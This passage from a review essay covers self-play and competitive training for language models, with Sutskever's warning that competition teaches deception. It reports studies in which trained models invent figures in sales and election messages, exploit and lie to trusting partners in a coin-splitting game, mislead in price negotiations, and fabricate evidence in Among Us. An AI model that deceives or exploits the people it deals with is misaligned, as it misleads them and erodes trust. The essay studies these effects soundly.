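| 0 | 0 |

The proposer therefore learns to pose problems that the solver can only just solve, much as PAIRED's generator learned to produce environments that were hard but solvable. Li and colleagues think games have an advantage because the proposer cannot manipulate a game's result. A proposer whose reward depends on agreement between answers might learn to pose questions that produce the right amount of agreement without teaching the solver anything.

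The players interact in SPIRAL, Stratagem, MARSHAL and the second stage of GameSmith, because each move changes what the other player faces. In poker, each player also has to reason about what the other knows. Both players run on the same weights, though, so neither ever plays an opponent with different habits. The hide-and-seek agents shared a network too. The first stage of GameSmith involves no interaction between players, because the student only copies transcripts.

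Methods in which a proposer writes one question and a solver gives one answer fall in between. The solver cannot respond to the proposer during a problem, and the proposer acts more like a designer of environments than an opponent. These methods still fit the manifesto's definition of an autocurriculum, since each role's progress changes the challenges the other faces. But they leave out negotiation, hidden intentions and the other social problems that, according to the manifesto, would make the curriculum rich.

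### Sutskever's objection

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was once among the most enthusiastic supporters of self-play. *An observation on self-play*, a forum post, describes a 2017 talk in which he suggested that human intelligence grew quickly because people competed for standing within their tribe, so that the main threat to survival was "less the lion and more the other humans". The manifesto made a similar argument two years later. The post guessed that Sutskever had returned to self-play at his new company.

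In November 2025 he gave a more sceptical view in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Self-play had interested him because it could improve models with computing power alone, at a time when human data was running out. But he considers competition between agents, at least in its traditional form, "too narrow". It develops skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy, and is useful if those are the skills one wants. Competing to win can also teach a model to deceive.

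He thinks two parts of the idea survive. One is adversarial checking, as in debate, or in systems where one model tries to prove a claim and another looks for mistakes. The other is variety. He believes language models resemble each other because they learned from the same data. If several agents work on one problem and can see what the others are doing, each has a reason to try something different. Crowded clams spread out for a similar reason in the 2018 work. Self-play systems for language models cannot test this idea, because both players are the same model and only the game's result counts.

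SPIRAL and MARSHAL were already public when Patel asked why there were no public proposals of self-play working with language models. Their results contradict the strict form of Sutskever's claim, because models trained only on games became better at mathematics, which is not on his list of skills. The hide-and-seek agents, by contrast, gained little even on new tasks with the same boxes.

The difference probably lies in what the models knew beforehand. Noughts and crosses cannot teach the theorems that competition problems require, so the games must mostly have helped the models use mathematics they had already learned from human text. The small gains on models that could already reason support this reading. So do GameSmith's controls, where most of the improvement came from practice at reasoning, whether or not the practice was a game.

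These results also do not show that self-play can do without human data, the prospect that first attracted Sutskever to it. Every one of these systems starts from a model trained on human writing, and GameSmith also uses a larger teacher model and has GPT-5 design the games. AlphaStar likewise played very poorly when trained without human games. Self-play may save people the work of writing more problems and answers, but nobody has shown that it can replace the data that gave the models their knowledge.

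His wider worry is that today's models generalise poorly. He compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, but has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100 hours. Exam scores are not enough to tell whether game-trained models are more like the second student. A useful experiment would start from the same model and compare self-play on games with the same amount of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems that a program can check, then test both resulting models on tasks that neither was trained on. GameSmith compares games with other problems only in the imitation stage, so it is still unclear how much opponents add to reinforcement learning.

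### Founders and laboratories in 2026

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo at DeepMind, founded the largest venture based on learning without human data, the London company Ineffable Intelligence. *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, an article in The Decoder, reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they rest on human knowledge. His company aims to build a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every important way, that learns endlessly and discovers the foundations of knowledge for itself. A second Decoder article, *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, describes talks on a first funding round of about $1 billion. By September 2026 the company was worth $5 billion, according to Kahn's Fortune article *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans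 from Google DeepMind* (2026). Wojciech Czarnecki, whom Fortune pictures among the cofounders, co-authored the AlphaStar paper.

Silver told Wired that human data is a kind of fossil fuel that gave the field a remarkable shortcut, and he compared systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source (Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* reproduces the remarks in Portuguese). He wants such systems to discover new forms of science, technology, government and economics. In a 2025 paper, he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, predicted that agents would soon learn mainly from their own experience, helped by world models, which simulate internally what the agents' actions will lead to.

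This is a weaker endorsement of multi-agent autocurricula than it may seem. Fortune reports that the company will use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs, and self-play was central to those. But Silver's published case is about trial and error, continual learning and simulation, and an agent can do all three without a rival. Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models before founding Core Automation, also emphasises continual learning. According to The Decoder, many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, and some at DeepMind, still expect much more progress from language models.

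Google DeepMind describes a later role for interaction between agents, once the agents are already general. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay for the company's DeepMind Institute, lists better coordination among agents as one of four routes to superintelligence, the same four that *From AGI to ASI* discusses.

Silver's plan is also limited by how accurately the environment can be simulated. AlphaZero could learn from millions of games because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move does. A power grid, one of the applications that Folha de Pernambuco mentions, has no such exact rules, so agents would have to learn in an approximate simulation. The hide-and-seek agents learned to exploit errors in their simulation.

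## Language models trained to compete and bargain

SPIRAL and MARSHAL measured whether playing games made language models better at mathematics and at solving problems in groups. Their tests give little information about how a model treats someone it could mislead. To check Sutskever's warning that competing to win can teach deception, researchers have to put models in situations where they benefit from misleading others or taking more than a fair share.

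### Winning customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over an audience. They use the title to mean competitive success that comes with less honest or less safe behaviour. In the sales task, a model writes a pitch from a product's Amazon description. In the elections task, it turns a candidate's biography into a short speech, and in the social media task, it turns a news article into a post. The instructions always require the model to stay faithful to the source.

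The model wrote two versions of each message. A simulated audience of twenty people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, commented on both versions, and each person chose one. Each had a short biography, sometimes that of a film character such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

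The trained models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 8 billion parameters each. They were tested on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per task, and GPT-4o checked their messages for problems. The table shows the results of training with text feedback. The win rate is how often the trained model was chosen over its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
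|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading claims | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading claims | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Populist language | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| | | | Invented figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Populist language | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| | | | Invented figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
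| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| | | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.0% | 1.4% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In one election speech, a line about defending the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left". In a post about a bombing, the model gave the death toll as 80, although the article's figure was at least 78.

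Nine of the ten problems became more common, but the increases are less dramatic than the paper's abstract suggests. The 188.6% increase it reports in social media disinformation is a rise from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing from the other. After training, about four more of Qwen's sales pitches contained misleading claims, and one of the three checks on the trained model gave the same rate as a check on the untrained one.

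The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language and misleading sales claims still increased, by 19% and 18% on average. The rate of invented figures in election speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

Real people may not choose as GPT-4o mini does, so El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the persuasive skill carries over to people, at least in sales, but it does not show that the rise in deception would last, because real customers can return a product and stop trusting the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise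 fabricated claims, but reply that shoppers may increasingly send AI assistants to buy for them, in which case a simulated customer is realistic.

The models compete for an audience, but this is not an autocurriculum because each model was trained only once, on choices between two of its own messages, and the audience never changed. An autocurriculum would need rivals that retrain in response or customers who learn to spot false claims. The model might adapt to such customers by becoming more honest or by lying more skilfully.

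### Reward, game or inherited habit

A trained model could behave badly for three reasons. Its training may reward bad behavior. The game may leave such behavior unpunished, because nobody can check the model's claims or retaliate. Or the model may have learned the behavior before this training, from the human text it was trained to predict or from its training as an assistant.

All three were present in El and Zou's experiment. The reward depended only on the audience's choice, the audience saw only the messages, and the untrained Llama model already invented figures in 7.8% of its posts. The experiment also lacks a control model trained on versions picked at random, which would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from retraining a model on its own writing.

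Tests on models not yet trained to compete or bargain show that their inherited habits vary with the situation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five open models with people and found that the models generally cooperated more. When opponents were reshuffled, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several models more than 80%. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation also differs between companies' models and between model generations. In competitive bidding, by contrast, *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports deception rates above 84% before the agents began to evolve. Explicit permission to deceive made their messages more deceptive but did not help them win.

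### Cooperative models become greedy

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether cooperative models become greedy in training, which would show that inherited habits are not the whole explanation for their greed. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each played against a copy of themselves, and ordinary reinforcement learning trained each player to maximise its own reward.

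One game was the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the choices relabelled A and B, so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In another, the players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, required the players to talk.

In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends a message, then asks for a number of coins. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their requests, so two players who both ask for ten get five each.

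The best joint plan is for both players to be honest about their hands and let the player with the winning hand take all the coins. This earns 100 points a round, or 50 per player on average, since each has the winning hand half the time. The table gives a player's average score when the messages are honest.

| | Partner gives way with a losing hand | Partner always asks for ten |
|---|---|---|
| Player gives way with a losing hand | 50 | 25 |
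| Player always asks for ten | 52.5 | 27.5 |

A player who always asks for ten raises their own average by 2.5 points, whatever the partner does, and lowers the partner's by 25. The game is therefore a social dilemma, because a small gain for one player causes a much larger loss for the other.

Every model that Piche and colleagues trained nevertheless became greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models at first scored more than greedy players would, then gradually began to defect. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands, since they had no reason to lie to a partner who would ask for all ten coins anyway, and then asked for all the coins themselves.

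The models did learn to lie to a more trusting partner. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 updates, the small model was exploiting the large one. For example, it sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, which would mean that it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer, and the large model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, had the same result.

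When Piche and colleagues instead rewarded each player with the sum of both payoffs, the models learned to cooperate and averaged 49.9 points with copies of themselves, so the selfish reward was a cause of the greed. But these cooperative models scored only 17.5 points against greedy ones, which scored 50.6.

The researchers then kept the rules and the selfish reward but replaced GPT-OSS-120B with a frozen model that cooperates but punishes greed. The learner had lied when trained against GPT-OSS-120B, but now it became cooperative, because cooperation earned it more. A selfish reward therefore leads to bad behaviour when the partner lets that behaviour succeed.

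### Restoring reciprocity

Piche and colleagues produced the partner that punishes greed with a method called Advantage Alignment. Like LOLA, it accounts for how a player's actions affect what the other player does later, but it needs much less computation, so it can work with language models. Let Aₜ be the player's advantage in round t, meaning how much better the rest of the game went for it than usual after its move, and Bₜ the partner's. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move in proportion to Aₜ. Advantage Alignment uses

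Aₜ + βγBₜ(γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …)

The sum in brackets measures how well recent rounds went for the player, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose β and γ are both 1, and a generous move lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3, while a greedy move does the reverse.

| Move | Recent rounds went well (sum of +2) | Recent rounds went badly (sum of −2) |
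|---|---|---|
| Generous | −1 + 3 × 2 = 5 | −1 − 3 × 2 = −7 |
| Greedy | 1 − 3 × 2 = −5 | 1 + 3 × 2 = 7 |

The training therefore favours generosity after good treatment and greed after bad treatment, which is close to tit-for-tat. In Trust-and-Split, the resulting models averaged 41.6 points when playing copies of themselves. Against greedy models they got 26.2, and the greedy models got 30.0.

With this method, two of eight runs still produced greedy models. When the researchers tried it on Olmo, a model from another family, the model's output became malformed in all three runs. The training algorithm also requires information about how well the other player is doing, which independent competitors would not normally reveal. The trained models reciprocate, but they also exploited partners who always cooperated, scoring 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1.

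Variety among co-players helped Piche and colleagues' models less than it helped those of Weis and colleagues, small sequence models that learned to cooperate after playing half their games against simple players with random rules. Piche and colleagues had their models play half their games against past versions of themselves. All the runs still became greedy without the extra term, but with it, playing against past versions raised the average score in the hats, books and balls game from 83, about what greedy players get, to 111.

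The kind of variety among opponents may explain the difference. Past versions of a model that is becoming greedy are mostly greedy too, whereas the random players include some that reward cooperation, so an agent gains by working out whom it is facing. Weis and colleagues argue that their recipe should suit large language models, which already adapt to what they read within a conversation and learn from diverse data, but they did not test it on one. *EpiAgent* (2026) takes a step in this direction by giving a 3-billion-parameter model several personas that bargain and bet differently.

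Learning to influence a partner can also help both sides. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, language-model agents steered learning partners towards outcomes that benefited both in games such as Stag Hunt.

*You Only Align Once* (2026) takes the opposite approach to tit-for-tat. Its training examples, written by the language model Kimi-K2, show an agent that keeps cooperating after others exploit it and tries to persuade them instead of threatening to punish them. This avoids spirals of retaliation, but the cooperators' result in Trust-and-Split shows the risk if persuasion fails.

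### Haggling over a price

Bargaining gives models more opportunities to mislead. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) have models negotiate sales of everyday goods such as rice. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and the buyer's maximum is always higher, so a deal is always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a message and name a price. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

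The researchers first tested five models without further training, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In some games, only one side knew both sides' price limits. A separate model rated that side's honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), with 2 for withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they usually misled the other side without lying outright. In one game, a seller that could accept as little as $1.29 presented $1.95 as a fair price with a small markup.

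Before the training, the better-informed side already tended to mislead the other side but lacked the skill to profit from it. The less-informed side got the better deal, taking between 58% and 70% of the available gain. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the better-informed side tended to concede towards the ambitious prices that the other side named.

Reinforcement learning on profit made the models better at getting good deals but also less honest. When both sides trained together, the sellers gained more than the buyers, and the total gain was lower than with untrained models. Any deal in this game realises the whole gain, so more negotiations must have failed as both sides became tougher.

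Training can also produce a tougher negotiator when the opponent doesn't learn. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer against a fixed copy of the same model as the seller. The buyer's reward was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, for example, a price of $35 earned a reward of 15/20 = 0.75. The reward was 0 for no deal and −1 for an offer over budget.

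At first the buyer opened close to its budget. By update 12 it had learned to open very low, but many negotiations ended in deadlock. After about update 20 it began to use persuasion to win low prices without losing the deal. These stages resemble those of hide-and-seek. However, the seller never changed, so each new problem came from the buyer's previous solution.

The trained buyer got better prices than models more than ten times its size. It also coped with hostile sellers and with stronger sellers than it had trained with, so its skill transferred to new co-players within the same task. The researchers rejected any seller reply that offered a price below the seller's cost, so the buyer could not profit from such mistakes. But the reward depends only on the price and on following the rules, so a false argument that lowers the price is rewarded as much as a true one.

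Training does not always produce tougher bargainers. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made its models more inclined to close deals, which worked against the selectivity they had learned by imitation.

### Lying and catching liars in Among Us

Unlike in bargaining, the model's reward in the party game Among Us depends on discovering the truth. Most players are crewmates, who win by finishing tasks or voting out a hidden imposter, while the imposter tries to kill them. After someone reports a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a text version with four crewmates and one imposter, all played by a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

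They added two kinds of training to ordinary reinforcement learning on wins and losses. To improve listening, they trained the model to name the imposter after every message, using the correct answer as the target. To improve speaking, a crewmate's reward for a message was the change in the total probability that the other crewmates gave to the true imposter. For example, if Green is the imposter and three other crewmates put the probability of that at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 before a message and at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 after it, the speaker earns 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5. Imposters earned the negative of this change, so they gained by leading crewmates away from the truth.

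With both additions, the crewmates won about twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning alone. Most of the improvement came from the listening training, without which the models lost the ability to identify the imposter and voted more or less at random. The advantage held in new room layouts and with different numbers of tasks and players, but the researchers did not test whether the models became better at detecting lies outside the game.

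Crewmates learned to accuse suspects and describe what they had seen, but also to invent evidence, often against the right person. Their reward depended on whether the others' beliefs moved towards the truth, and a convincing lie could achieve that. These lies helped the speaker's own team, so a model can learn to deceive while learning to cooperate. Sarkar and colleagues think this behaviour could be dangerous outside the game and want future training to reward truthfulness.

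The imposters learned to copy the way crewmates talked and to accuse someone else. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support other players' claims, so they sometimes helped the imposter. This was an autocurriculum, because the two sides took turns training against each other, but after a few rounds the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%.

Private conventions were a problem here too. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, which works only if the imposter does not know the rule. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others had a partner that would not adopt their convention.

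### Small models

The models in these training experiments had between 1.5 billion and 30 billion parameters, apart from one side experiment of El and Zou's. Larger models might better understand that lying is wrong, or better foresee that greed will provoke retaliation. Tests on models without this training are evidence against relying on size, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 misled their bargaining partners as readily as a 9-billion-parameter model did, and a much smaller model exploited GPT-OSS-120B.

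In a side experiment, El and Zou trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service. In the sales task, the trained model was chosen over its untrained version about 58% of the time, but they report only its success, not its honesty. OpenAI's service rejected the elections task for training and accepted the other two.

Both OpenAI models ran with little reasoning effort, which may also have made the victims in Trust-and-Split easier to fool. Piche and colleagues noticed that GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about the arithmetic but not about whether its partner might be lying.
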